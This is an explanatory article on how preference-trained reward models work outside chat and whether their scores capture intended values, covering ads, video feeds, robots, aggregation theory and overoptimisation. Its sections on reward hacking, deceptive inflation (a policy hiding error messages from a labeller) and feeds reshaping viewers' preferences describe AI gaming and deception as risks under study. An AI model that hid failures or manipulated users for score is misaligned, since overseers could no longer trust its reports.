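# Reward models trained on human preferences outside chat: do they capture intended values?

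## What a preference reward model is and where it is used outside chat

A reward model is a learned function that gives an output a score meant to predict how much people prefer it. The output may be a sentence, a picture, a video in a feed or a robot's movement. Engineers use reward models when they can recognise a good result but cannot write a rule for it. They collect human judgements on a sample of outputs, fit a function to those judgements, and use it to score far more outputs than people could review. They use the scores to train or select the behaviour of another system, called the policy, which may be a text generator, a ranker or a robot controller.

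The method is best known from chatbots such as ChatGPT, where it is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Outside chat, engineers use it and closely related methods to rank videos, write advertisements, pick persuasive messages, improve generated images and train robots. Each use has an intended value, which is the goal that the designers or the people affected want the system to serve, and a training signal, which is whatever the engineers can record. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his RLHF textbook, Lambert calls preference data a proxy signal, which engineers need because nobody can write down exactly what people want from an output.

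### Two wordings of one advertisement

A preference comparison is a judgement that one of two outputs is better than the other. For *AdParaphrase v2.0*, Murakami, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a crowdsourcing service to collect 16,460 pairs of ad texts that word the same offer differently, with ten workers judging each pair. Workers picked the more attractive text, or skipped the pair if the two seemed equal. In one pair, translated here from Japanese, nobody picked "Up to 50% discount on your first purchase" and nine workers picked "Get up to 50% off on your first purchase". The guidelines suggested aspects to consider, such as which text was more clickable and which was easier to understand. The researchers shuffled the order of the options and included identical pairs to catch workers who were not reading.

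Votes as lopsided as the one on the discount are unusual. Over the whole dataset, the workers' agreement had a Fleiss's kappa of 0.167, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is unanimity. Kappa was 0.480 on the 3,570 pairs where at least eight workers preferred the same text, though selecting pairs for agreement was bound to raise it. When the texts in these pairs differed in their use of brackets, workers tended to prefer the one with brackets, with an association of 0.907 out of a possible 1. Any reward model that fits these choices well will therefore give higher scores to text with brackets. That may be sensible, since Japanese advertisers use brackets to set off key information. But the preference may also be a visual habit unrelated to whether the offer suits the reader, and we can't tell which from the comparisons alone.

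Murakami and colleagues went on to train text generators directly on the comparisons. In the less direct method, engineers first fit a reward model to the comparisons, then use its scores to train or select the generator.

### From comparisons to a score

The step from votes to scores rests on the Bradley-Terry model, an assumption that two statisticians published in 1952. It holds that the chance of preferring one output to another is a logistic function of the difference in their scores. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two wordings. Then

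P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If two wordings score 1.2 and 0.2, the difference is 1, and the formula gives about a 73% chance that a reader prefers the first. The prediction depends only on this difference, so adding 100 to both scores would not change it. Scores therefore have no natural zero, and a high score does not guarantee that the wording is good in absolute terms.

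For text, the function r is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the training rule by maximising the probability of the choices that people actually made. For each comparison this gives

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

where σ is the logistic function, σ(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)). If a reader picks the wording with the score of 1.2, the loss is 0.31. If the reader picks the other one, the loss is 1.31, and the correction to the gap is also larger, because it is proportional to the probability that the model had given to the choice the reader did not make (0.27 in the first case, 0.73 in the second). Many readers pulling in both directions settle the gap where it matches their split. A vote of seven to three, which another pair in the Japanese dataset received, corresponds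 to a gap of about 0.85.

A vote of nine to nil is harder to fit, since no finite gap between scores matches it exactly. One remedy is to assume that people sometimes answer at random. If the assumed rate is 10%, no predicted probability can exceed 95%, and a single careless answer can no longer change a score very much.

### From simulated robots to language and images

That 10% allowance comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which gave the method its modern form. Its experiments used Atari games and simulated robots. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of a task, then compared pairs of clips of the policy's behaviour, each one to two seconds long. The policy acted and learned from the predicted rewards while the contractors compared clips and the reward model was repeatedly refitted to the growing set of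 comparisons. The researchers trained several reward models and chose the pairs of clips on which their predictions differed most, but this selection rule hurt performance on some tasks.

Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, so a whole experiment required between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. With about an hour of this feedback, the researchers taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, which they saw no clear way to specify with a handwritten reward.

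Unlike advertisements, most of the other tasks came with a score of their own, such as the points in a game, which the researchers hid from the learner and used afterwards as a check. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces how the method spread to tasks without such a score. In 2019 researchers trained language models on people's choices among four continuations of a text. Work on summarisation then used pairs instead, and question answering and general chat followed. Developers of image generators adopted the same method, with people choosing between pictures made from one prompt. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick object that the optimisation tools were carried over from control engineering without its clear notion of success. They add that developers had rarely released their reward models or evaluated them rigorously, although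 these models are where human values enter the system. That criticism was fair in 2023, but by late 2025 Lambert could list more than a dozen benchmarks for reward models, several of them for systems that handle images.

### Putting the score to work

The simplest use is best-of-k selection: generate k candidates and use the one that the reward model scores highest. The generator itself does not change. *Evaluating and Pricing Advertisements in AI-Generated Responses* (Turner-Smith, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to choose among candidate advertisements. Adding candidates raises the top score, but it also creates more chances for the model's errors to determine which candidate is chosen. Suppose that a score is the sum of true quality and an unrelated error, both following a bell curve of the same width. The model will then rank three in four random pairs correctly. The highest-scoring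 of 16 candidates will score about 1.8 standard deviations above the average, but on average only half of that margin will come from quality, and the other half will come from error.

Reinforcement learning changes the generator. The policy produces an output, receives the score as its reward, and shifts probability towards outputs that scored well, over many rounds. Left alone it will drift into outputs unlike anything the raters ever saw, where the score means little. Engineers therefore charge the policy for moving away from the model it started as. For a prompt x and an output y, the standard objective is to maximise the average of

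r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives to the output, π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gave to it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own outputs is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. With β at 0.1, the penalty reduces the reward by 0.3 points for a wording that the policy produces 20 times as often as the starting model did. The penalty is the same whether the policy drifts towards better advertisements or towards gibberish.

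In a feed, a preference score is typically only one term in a ranking formula. The recommender makes several predictions for each video, such as whether the viewer will click, whether she will like it, and whether she would call it satisfying if asked, and the formula combines them. Say video A has a 30% chance of a click and a 40% chance of a "satisfied" answer, while video B has 20% and 60%. With a weight of 1 on clicks and 0.3 on satisfaction, A wins by 0.42 to 0.38. If the operator doubles the weight on satisfaction, B wins by 0.56 to 0.54, even though viewers' preferences haven't changed. *USM* (2024), a study of surveys inside a video feed, trains a model on viewers' survey answers and feeds its predictions into the recommender. At YouTube, *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) replaces the hand-tuned formula with a learned one, which takes predictions of short-term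 behaviour as input and is optimised for long-term satisfaction. The component predictions in such systems usually come from ordinary yes-or-no classification, without pairwise comparisons.

Engineers can also train a policy on preferences without a separate reward model. If a policy exactly maximises the reinforcement learning objective above, the reward r(x, y) equals β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula takes the difference between the rewards of two outputs, so the comparisons can train the policy in a single step. This is direct preference optimisation (DPO), one of the methods that Murakami and colleagues call preference tuning. The policy then contains an implicit reward, though Zhong, Shen and colleagues (2025) note in *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* that implicit rewards are generally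 worse at scoring than explicit models.

### Where the labels come from

The source of the judgement and the purpose behind it differ widely from one use to another.

| Use | Who gives the label | What the label is | What value is intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video recommendation | Viewers, mostly without being asked | Clicks, likes and watch time; sometimes an answer to a short survey | Satisfaction that lasts; for the operator, continued use |
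| Advertising | Crowdworkers, or the people who see the advertisement | A choice between two wordings; the click rate of each wording | Sales for the advertiser; a useful and honest offer for the reader |
| Political persuasion | People who read a message and then report their views | A change in stated opinion compared with people who did not read it | For the campaign, a changed mind; for the reader, a better-informed one |
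| Image generation | Paid annotators or users of an image tool | A choice between pictures made from one prompt | A picture that fits the request and looks good |
| Summarisation | Paid annotators | A choice between two summaries of one text | An accurate account for someone who will not read the original |
| Robotics | Contractors, as in the study by Christiano and colleagues | A choice between two short clips | The task done properly and without damage |

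Paid comparisons record what hired raters choose when they follow particular instructions and see both options side by side, which is seldom how people see advertisements. Individual choices are noisy, but the average can be very steady. *LLMAdBench* (2026) had annotators compare ways of placing an advertisement in an AI-written answer, then repeatedly split their judgements into random halves and estimated the preferences separately in each half. The split-half reliability was 0.975 for labelled advertisements and 0.966 for unlabelled ones. This is compatible with the kappa of 0.167 for the Japanese advertisements, because kappa measures agreement between individual workers, while split-half reliability measures the consistency of averages over many workers. Steady averages support claims about the typical rater, but they don't show whether that rater wants what a user wants.

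Survey ratings come from actual users and concern something they have just experienced, so they are the closest of these labels to a stated preference about the product itself. Their weakness is that few users respond. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes a one-touch questionnaire at the bottom of the video, and even that drew a response rate below 2%. The answers it did get were informative, since viewers who chose "dissatisfied" engaged less with that video than they did with videos on average, and those who chose "satisfied" engaged more. Extending this result to viewers who ignored the question requires an assumption about why they ignored it.

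By contrast, every viewer produces engagement signals all day, without extra effort and without intending to express a judgement. A person may watch a video to the end because it is good or because it is infuriating. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026), a study of ranking in short-video feeds, argues that behavioural signals capture only fragments of what a viewer wants and carry their own bias. It measures this bias by comparing the ranking that behavioural predictions give on average with the ranking that questionnaire answers give. Engagement data therefore support claims about what people do on a platform, but they support claims about what people want only after a check of this kind.

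Outcome feedback is a label taken from what happened after people saw the output, such as a change of opinion or the click rate of an advertisement. A click is an engagement signal when a recommender treats it as a sign that one person liked a video, and outcome feedback when an advertiser counts clicks over thousands of showings to find out which wording drew more. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, turned such click rates into pairs and trained on them with the Bradley-Terry loss, although no reader had compared the ads. Outcome feedback justifies a causal claim about that one outcome, provided that nothing else differed between the versions.

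Some labels do not come from people. Turner-Smith and colleagues wanted to predict whether readers would click on advertisements inside AI-written answers, but no public click records existed, and an earlier attempt to collect human ratings of click intent had found little agreement. They instead had a language model rate each advertisement on six features, such as relevance, novelty and urgency. A formula then multiplied the writing quality rating by the relevance rating, adjusted the result by up to half in either direction for personality, and averaged it over 30 simulated personas. The resulting score is reproducible, but whether it resembles human clicking cannot be determined from the labels alone.

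### Whose value

In reinforcement learning, "value" means a numerical estimate of future reward, while in discussions of AI alignment it means a moral or ethical principle. Lambert observes in *The Nature of Preferences* that papers on RLHF use both senses without always separating them. An intended value is a goal that someone holds, which doesn't exactly match either sense.

The reader of the half-price offer may want a true account of what she will pay. The advertiser wants sales, and the platform that shows the advertisement earns money when people click and come back. A political message affects its reader, the campaign behind it, and an electorate that lives with the result whether or not it saw the message. Third parties like the electorate hardly ever supply labels in any of the six uses. Their interests enter, if at all, through rules that the designers impose from outside.

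Lambert and colleagues argue that the organisation that builds an application still has to answer for whose preferences it includes and how it weighs them. They are responding to an optimistic claim, from a 2018 proposal, that reward modelling is agnostic about the ethical paradigm and the user's preferences, given enough feedback. A single score makes decisions about whose preferences count, and how much, hard to see, because it combines many considerations, and usually many people's preferences, into one number. Designers can keep some considerations apart, as Turner-Smith and colleagues did by building an evaluator that gives separate scores for relevance, coherence, advertising effectiveness and click intent. With separate scores, a gain for the advertiser at the reader's expense would at least be visible.

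### What it would take to show that a score captures the intended value

Developers who say a reward model captures what people want have usually shown only that it predicts labels, by testing it on labelled examples kept out of training. Its accuracy should be compared with how often the raters agree with each other. If workers split six to four on every pair, a model that always sides with the majority will match a randomly chosen worker only 60% of the time, which is about the best any model could do. The meaning of the result also depends on where the labels came from. Turner-Smith and colleagues report a correlation of 0.82 between their model's click-intent scores and held-out labels, which shows that the model has learned the persona formula. Their comparison with five human annotators, in which the model agreed with 86% of the pairwise judgements, is better evidence, but it measures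 which advertisement people prefer when asked rather than which they click.

It is harder for a reward model to stay accurate under optimisation. Labelled examples are mostly ordinary outputs, whereas best-of-k selection and reinforcement learning favour unusual ones, which the training data covers least. Past some point the score may keep rising while the intended value stalls or falls, which is called overoptimisation. Reward hacking is a specific behaviour that earns a high score without serving the intended value, such as bracketing every phrase in an advertisement. Lambert's examples from language models are repeated text, sudden switches of language, and mathematical reasoning that reads well but ends in a badly wrong answer. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting fresh comparisons throughout training kept the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model, a protection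 that a company lacks if it fits its model only once, on last year's data.

Neither result shows that anyone is better off. To show that, researchers would need to choose a measure of the intended value that was not used in training, then compare people who received the optimised system with people who did not, preferably assigned at random. Choosing the measure is the hardest part. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that clicks stand in for purchases, which are the real aim but too rare to train on. Counting purchases would measure value to the advertiser. To learn whether buyers were glad of what they bought, researchers would have to ask them some weeks later.

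## Theory: what comparisons can and cannot reveal

Mathematics can answer some questions about reward models before anyone runs an expensive trial that follows buyers for weeks. The usual approach is to assume that a company has unlimited comparisons and that its labellers follow a known rule. If even the best learning method fails to recover something under these ideal conditions, collecting more data of the same kind won't help. Most results in this area concern preference comparisons, but the model of video feeds described later concerns engagement signals.

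### Rewards that comparisons cannot tell apart

Two different reward functions could describe the task of a robot that carries parcels from a shelf, through a doorway, to a van. One gives 10 points when a parcel reaches the van. The other gives 4 points at the doorway and 6 at the van, and takes the 4 points back if the robot returns to the shelf. Both deduct a point for every knock the parcel takes. A completed delivery scores the same under both functions, however often the robot goes back and forth. People comparing completed deliveries would therefore make the same choices whichever function described what they wanted, and no number of these comparisons would distinguish the two.

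Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how far this ambiguity extends. The general version assigns a number Φ, called a potential, to every situation the robot can be in, and changes the reward for each step to

new reward = old reward + γ · Φ(next situation) − Φ(current situation)

where γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. In the parcel example, γ is 1, and Φ is 4 at the doorway and 0 elsewhere. Over a whole journey the potentials cancel one after another until only the starting one remains. If every journey starts from the same potential, every total shifts by the same amount, and the Bradley-Terry formula depends only on differences between totals. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited Bradley-Terry comparisons of whole journeys leave no other ambiguity,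 apart from the rewards for steps that never occur.

This is mostly good news, because a policy that maximises one of these totals also maximises the other. But the result holds only if labellers make mistakes in exactly the way the formula assumes. Suppose instead that they never make mistakes, and that they prefer an on-time parcel to a late one and a late parcel to a broken one. Rewards of 10, 9 and 0 fit their choices, and so do 10, 1 and 0. Now suppose the robot finds a shortcut that delivers half of its parcels on time and breaks the rest. The shortcut is worth 5 on average, which is worse than arriving late under the first set of rewards and better under the second. Error-free choices reveal only the order of the outcomes. Bradley-Terry labellers make more mistakes when two outcomes are close in value, so their error rate also reveals the size of the gap. If real people's errors follow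 a different pattern, the learned gaps will be wrong even with unlimited data.

One remedy is to have labellers choose between gambles, such as a late parcel versus a coin-flip between an on-time parcel and a broken one. Skalse and colleagues show that such choices reveal the relative sizes of the gaps in value between outcomes, without relying on labellers' mistakes. These questions are harder to answer, because labellers have to weigh odds as well as outcomes.

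Moving the policy to a new setting causes a different problem. If the warehouse installs a staircase, the old comparisons contain no information about using it, so the scores for stairs will depend on how the reward model happens to generalise. Learning from demonstrations, where a system watches an expert, is even more fragile. An expert chooses a step based on the average reward over the places it might lead. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the chances of reaching those places change, the learned reward for that step can be essentially anything, provided that rewards may depend on where a step ends up.

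The length of the clips also matters. When people compare fragments of every length, including a single step against no steps, their choices determine the reward for every step. Engineers more often show clips of equal length, as Christiano and colleagues did. Adding a point to the reward for every step then changes no comparison, because both clips gain equally. The extra point is harmless in a task of fixed duration, but in a task that the robot can finish early, it rewards the robot for taking longer.

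All of this assumes people judge a clip by adding up its rewards. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) argues that they instead judge how far the behaviour fell short of the best available decisions. People may also prefer a step because of what it makes possible later. For example, someone might favour a clip in which the robot drives to its charger, since a charged robot can deliver more parcels. A reward model fitted to that choice may reward charging itself, and the robot will then stay at the charger. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that this kind of confusion can be severe. In its constructed example, the best-fitting reward for each state equals the state's long-run value plus a constant. The policy that maximises this fitted reward gets an average true reward of −1 per step, while the best policy gets 0.75 for one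 choice of the example's parameters. The theorem shows that this failure is possible, but not how often people's comparisons produce it.

### Accurate reward models, bad policies

Even if the labels contain the right information and the reward model fits them almost perfectly, the policy can still turn out badly, because accuracy is an average over ordinary pairs, while optimisation favours whatever the model ranks highest. Suppose an advertiser has 10,000 possible wordings, and the reward model ranks them all correctly except one that falsely promises a refund, which it puts at the top instead of the bottom. Only one in 5,000 pairs includes that wording, so the model is 99.98% accurate, but an advertiser who uses the highest-scoring wording will publish the false promise every time.

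The penalty for moving away from the starting model helps if it is strong enough. Suppose the starting model produces every wording equally often, and the false promise scores 1 while the others score close to 0. The policy that maximises the reinforcement learning objective then uses the false promise about 69% of the time when β is 0.1, but only about 1.5% of the time when β is 0.2. The stronger penalty would suppress an excellent wording with the same score just as much, so choosing β well requires some idea of how far to trust high scores.

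If no score is off by more than 0.1, the top-scoring wording is at most 0.2 worse than the best one, because the model can have overrated the winner by at most 0.1 and underrated the best by at most 0.1. Tests on a sample of labelled pairs can't guarantee this, because they estimate the average error and may miss a large error in a rare case.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, used a simulation with language models to test how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the results of optimising for it. They trained ten reward models on comparisons with different shares of the labels flipped. Each reward model served in turn as the true goal, with the other nine as imperfect substitutes. They then optimised an 8-billion-parameter model towards each substitute and recorded how much of the achievable gain on the true goal it obtained. The rank correlation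 between accuracy and this gain was 0.75 for best-of-k selection and 0.61 for reinforcement learning, which ran without the penalty. Accuracy was a useful guide, but reward models with similar accuracy still produced policies of quite different quality. Because the true goal was itself a reward model of the same kind, the experiment can't show how far any of these policies would have departed from what people want.

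The same experiments suggest better tests. Accuracy best predicted the outcome of reinforcement learning when the test pairs compared a top-ranked answer with a middling one, which fits the idea that errors near the top do the most damage. Testing more candidate answers per prompt also improved the prediction, even when Wen and colleagues held the annotation budget fixed.

Accuracy doesn't measure how far apart a reward model's scores are, which also affects training. Reinforcement learning relies on score differences between outputs that the policy already produces often. If those differences are tiny, the policy has little to learn from, even when the ranking is perfect. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that the time needed to raise the true reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the variance of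 these scores. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. They also construct a perfectly accurate reward model that trains a policy arbitrarily more slowly than one that ranks almost every pair wrongly.

This second result assumes a simplified policy, and both concern the speed of training, so they don't imply that an inaccurate reward model produces a better final policy. They also don't apply to best-of-k selection, which uses only the order of the scores. In practice, they mean that how good a reward model is depends on the text generator it is used with. Different generators favour different outputs, and a reward model may score one generator's likely outputs far apart but another's almost the same. A benchmark that scores the reward model alone doesn't measure this difference.

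### Pooled votes and average welfare

The labels so far came from people who agreed about what was good. In this example, readers disagree about two wordings of a loan offer, x and y, where only y explains the fees. Sixty per cent of readers know how loans work and find the explanation slightly tedious, so they value x at 1.0 and y at 0.9. The other 40% can't use the offer without the explanation, so they value x at 0 and y at 1.0. Everyone votes for the wording they value more, and x wins by 60 to 40. A Bradley-Terry model matches this split with a gap of log(0.6/0.4), or 0.405, in favour of x. But y has the higher average value, at 0.94 compared with 0.60 for x.

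A reward model trained on these votes has no information about which group each voter belongs to. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information hidden context. They prove that when every pair of options appears equally often, the standard training method orders the options as the Borda count voting rule does, by the average share of votes each option wins against the others. This follows because, at the best fit, the average win rate that the scores predict for each option equals its actual average win rate. An option with a higher score has a higher predicted win rate, and therefore a higher actual one.

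The Borda count is a majority vote when there are two options, but with more, the result depends on which other options are included. Suppose a clumsy draft, w, that also explains the fees is added. The larger group ranks the three x, y, w, and the smaller group ranks them y, w, x. Wording x wins 60% of its votes against each rival. Wording y wins 40% against x and 100% against w, for an average of 70%. Wording y now gets the highest score, although nobody has changed their mind about x and y.

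Voters can exploit this. If everyone in the larger group pretends to prefer w to y, the average for y drops to 40% and x ranks first again at 60%. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that labellers who care about the result may therefore have a reason to misreport their preferences. This is unlikely with paid crowdworkers rating discounts, but more likely when the labellers are a platform's own users or a campaign's supporters.

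Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can, in general, recover the average values from the votes, and the loan offer shows why. In another population, 60% of readers might value x at 1.0 and y at 0, while 40% value x at 0.9 and y at 1.0. The votes would still be 60 to 40 for x, but the averages would be 0.96 for x and 0.40 for y. An algorithm given only the votes must return the same answer for both populations, which is wrong for one of them.

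The ordinary method orders the averages correctly when people's disagreements are similar for every option. Formally, each person's deviation from the average must be independent across options and have the same distribution for each, with mild conditions on its shape. Random slips and small differences of taste may come close to meeting these conditions. The loan offer doesn't, because readers disagree far more about x than about y.

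Average value isn't obviously the right target either. It gives more weight to people with strong feelings, which protects the readers who need to know the fees but would also favour a small group of fanatics. Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge this danger. Their result doesn't settle which rule is better, but it means that a company training on pooled comparisons is using the Borda count, even if unintentionally.

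The most direct remedy is to ask people to rate each option on a scale, as a satisfaction survey in a video feed does. If the ratings measure value faithfully, ordinary regression on them recovers the average value. But people use scales differently, and a reader who wants her group to prevail can exaggerate a rating as easily as she can misreport a vote.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that gives each output a range of scores instead of a single number, so that a wide range flags an output on which people disagree. They tested it on chat data in which half the comparisons rewarded helpfulness and half rewarded harmlessness, with no labels to show which was which. A standard reward model trained on the mixture scored a harmful answer above a safe one for 25.1% of prompts designed to elicit harm. When they scored each answer by the bottom 1% of its range, the best version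 of their method cut this to 13.4%, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. Scoring the loan offer this way would probably favour y, even in the second population, where y is the worse choice, because the method still learns only from votes.

The remaining option is to fit a separate reward model for each person. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) tried this with 30 participants in two tasks outside chat. Twenty-one people judged whether a simulated agent picking apples among other agents' orchards was behaving respectfully, and nine decided whom a self-driving car should endanger in an unavoidable crash. The researchers compared small neural networks trained on one person's labels with networks trained on everyone's. They also had a language model discuss a few examples with each participant and then act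 as that person's reward model.

| Task and method | Labels or examples per person | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Respectful behaviour, pooled network | 30 | 48% |
| Respectful behaviour, individual network | 30 | 59% |
| Respectful behaviour, individual dialogue | 4 | 68% |
| Crash decisions, pooled network | 30 | 77% |
| Crash decisions, individual network | 30 | 79% |
| Crash decisions, individual dialogue | 6 | 65% |

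For respectful behaviour, the pooled network learned nothing useful despite having 21 times as much data. The scores for that task adjust for unequal numbers of each answer, and guessing would score 50%. Participants agreed more about the crashes, and there pooling barely lowered the scores. When the networks worked from pictures of the crash scenes, pooling raised the score from 67% to 77%. Whether individual models are worthwhile therefore depends on how much people differ, which a company can estimate from a sample before paying for the models.

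Building a separate model for each person takes considerable time. The dialogue about respect took 16 minutes per person on average, which would be about 267,000 hours for a million users. Many outputs also have to be the same for everybody, such as a city's billboard or a self-driving car's policy towards pedestrians. Someone still has to decide how to combine the individual scores for these, though separate models at least make that decision explicit.

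### Labellers who see only part of what happened

Even a single labeller with settled values can give misleading comparisons if she can't see everything that matters. For example, people rating a summary may not have read the original, and people comparing two advertisements seldom know whether the product works. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment in which evaluators misread the movements of a simulated robot hand.

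In their own example, an assistant installs software and the labeller sees only the log. The assistant can run a command that hides error messages. Suppose that a failed installation with a visible error is worth −5, a hidden failure is worth −6 because it is harder to repair, and not attempting the installation is worth 0. When the log is blank, the labeller can't tell a hidden failure from no attempt. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that the assistant hid a failure, she values a blank log at −0.6. She will therefore prefer it to a visible error, and the reward model will learn to favour hiding errors. With these values, she would prefer the visible error only if she thought the chance of a hidden failure was above five in six.

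Lang and colleagues generalise from this case. They assume that the labeller forms a belief about what happened from what she saw, and then compares outcomes by their expected value under that belief, with Bradley-Terry errors. They also assume that what she sees follows from what happened without any randomness. Training on her comparisons then maximises apparent value, and

apparent value = true value + overestimate − underestimate

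A policy that appears best but isn't has higher apparent value and lower true value than a policy that is best but doesn't appear so. It must therefore make the labeller overestimate more, underestimate less, or both. Lang and colleagues call the first tendency deceptive inflation. They use the term overjustification when a policy gives up true value to correct an underestimate, like a student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving how hard he worked and leaves no time to plan the next step.

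The theorem holds whether or not the policy intends anything. It applies equally to DPO, which skips the separate reward model, because the problem lies in the comparisons. It doesn't establish how large the effects are with real labellers. The paper's experiments used simulated labellers in two tiny environments. In the one with hidden error messages, behaviour switched between honest and deceptive exactly at the predicted point. In the other, where the incentive was to produce overlong logs, behaviour matched the prediction in all but four of the settings tested.

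If engineers knew what the labeller believed when she saw each log, they could correct for it. In simulated tests with known beliefs, this correction produced the best policy in three of the four cases where ordinary training had failed. It can't fix the fourth case. If two outcomes always look the same to the labeller, her comparisons reveal only their average reward, weighted by her beliefs, so a reward function can give a huge bonus to the worse outcome and still fit the data as well as the true one.

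Small errors about what the rater believes do only limited harm when no such ambiguity exists, but finding out what people believe about each output takes a lot of work. A cheaper plan might combine many quick comparisons with fewer from people who have inspected everything. For advertisements, that could mean paying a few raters to buy and use the product.

### When people choose what they do not value

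A viewer can know everything about a video, watch it anyway, and wish she hadn't. A system trained on her engagement will treat that lapse as a preference. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) asks what it would take for such a viewer to steer the recommender towards what she values. He models her as having a deliberate part that decides whether to start a video and an impulsive part that determines how long she watches. When the chance of stopping is the same at every moment, his model reduces to an earlier one by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan.

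Suppose a recommender can offer a user either a tempting video, which she watches for 10 minutes and values at 0.9, or a rewarding one, which she watches for 4 minutes and values at 1.0. The recommender maximises watch time, so it will keep offering the tempting video unless she starts it less than 40% of the time. Each time she refuses it, she gives up 0.9 in value now in return for better recommendations later.

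Whether that is worth it depends on how far ahead she looks. When other viewers' habits have made the tempting video the default, and viewers like her are too few to change it cheaply, Shirali shows that she will refuse only if

horizon > value of rewarding video / (value of rewarding video − value of tempting video)

where the horizon is roughly the number of recommendations over which she plans. Here it must exceed 1.0/0.1, or 10. If the tempting video were worth only 0.5, a horizon of 2 would be enough. Temptations that are nearly as good as the real thing are thus the hardest to escape, since each refusal gives up more and gains less. A viewer with a shorter horizon keeps watching, and over many sessions she loses far more than the effort of steering would have cost her.

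A "not interested" button would help, even though pressing it is a nuisance, because the viewer could signal what she wants without giving up as much. If pressing it lowers her utility by 0.05, the required horizon in the example falls from 10 to 6.9. The button is another form of richer label, and one that is easy for the platform to add. But the model assumes that viewers know what each kind of video is worth to them and that the recommender correctly infers how they behave, and both assumptions are optimistic. It also assumes that the platform wants watch time. A platform that wanted viewer satisfaction could change the recommender's objective directly, and viewers would not have to do this signaling.

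### Systems that change the preferences they learn from

Every result so far assumes that people's values stay fixed while the system learns them, but a feed that runs for months may change them. Suppose a viewer starts by valuing documentaries at 0.6 and angry commentary at 0.3. After a month of angry commentary, she values it at 0.8 and documentaries at 0.2. If the operator refits the reward model every month, the feed's score will rise from 0.3 to 0.8. The feed is still worth only 0.3 by her original values, and documentaries would have been worth twice as much.

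A policy trained for long-term satisfaction has an incentive to change viewers' preferences whenever they are easier to shift than to satisfy. Comparisons can't reveal this problem, because in each one the viewer honestly reports what they want that day. Planning over a shorter period removes this incentive, but the feed may still change people by accident and will neglect benefits that take time to arrive.

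It is hard to say whether a person's earlier or later values should count. If the earlier values always take priority, the system can never help someone acquire a taste for opera, even though she might later be very glad of it. If the later values always take priority, manipulating people is justified whenever it succeeds. Requiring a change to be acceptable under both sets of values rules out the worst cases, but also many harmless ones in which people grow out of something. Asking people in advance how they would like to change seems better than any fixed rule, at least for changes they can foresee.

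Blair and colleagues observed a mild version of this while collecting labels. After a participant explained some judgements about the apple-picking agent, the language model guessed which features mattered to that person and suggested others. Seven of the 21 participants then revised their definition of respect, and several said in interviews that the suggestions had led them to reconsider. The revised definitions may well have been better thought out, but the system that learned these people's values had also helped to shape them, and less neutral suggestions would presumably have shaped them differently.

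### The objection to preferences as a target

A deeper objection is that preferences are the wrong target even when they are stable, informed and fully visible. A comparison records which option someone chose but not why, and the reason may just be habit, as with the brackets in the Japanese advertisements. People can also have cruel preferences, or preferences they formed because they had few alternatives, and satisfying these may do no good.

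A single score also assumes that all values trade off against each other at some rate. Someone choosing between a tactful summary of her medical results and a blunt one may find neither better without regarding them as equal. If they were equal, a small improvement to the tactful one, such as making it slightly shorter, would make her prefer it, but it might not. The Bradley-Terry model cannot represent this and would treat her hesitation as a tie.

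On this view, designers should build a system to meet standards that suit its role. An advertisement should be truthful, whether or not readers prefer the truthful version, and a summary should be faithful to its original. People affected by the system would have to agree on these standards, and a high preference score would not justify breaking them.

The best answer accepts much of this and treats preferences as evidence of what is good, not as its definition. Someone has to interpret standards, for example by judging whether a particular advertisement is misleading. Engineers can collect such judgements as comparisons, fit a reward model to them, and keep its score separate from the attractiveness score. They can also set a minimum honesty score that every advertisement must meet, however attractive it is.

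The same mathematical limits apply when the question is changed in this way. A model trained to predict "which is more misleading?" can still be wrong about the outputs it scores highest, and its labellers may still not know the facts. They will also disagree about how to apply the standard. When 21 people applied a similar standard, respectfulness, to an agent in a simple simulated orchard, they used 12 different features of its behaviour between them, and only one pair relied on the same set.

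## Experiments where the true goal can be measured

Theorems show that a reward model can fail, but not how soon or how badly. To find out, researchers use tasks where they already have a trusted measure of the goal, such as game points or an answer key. They hide this measure from the learner, train a reward model on comparisons or other labels, and optimise a policy against the reward model in stages. At each stage they record the reward model's score and the trusted measure, which shows where overoptimisation begins.

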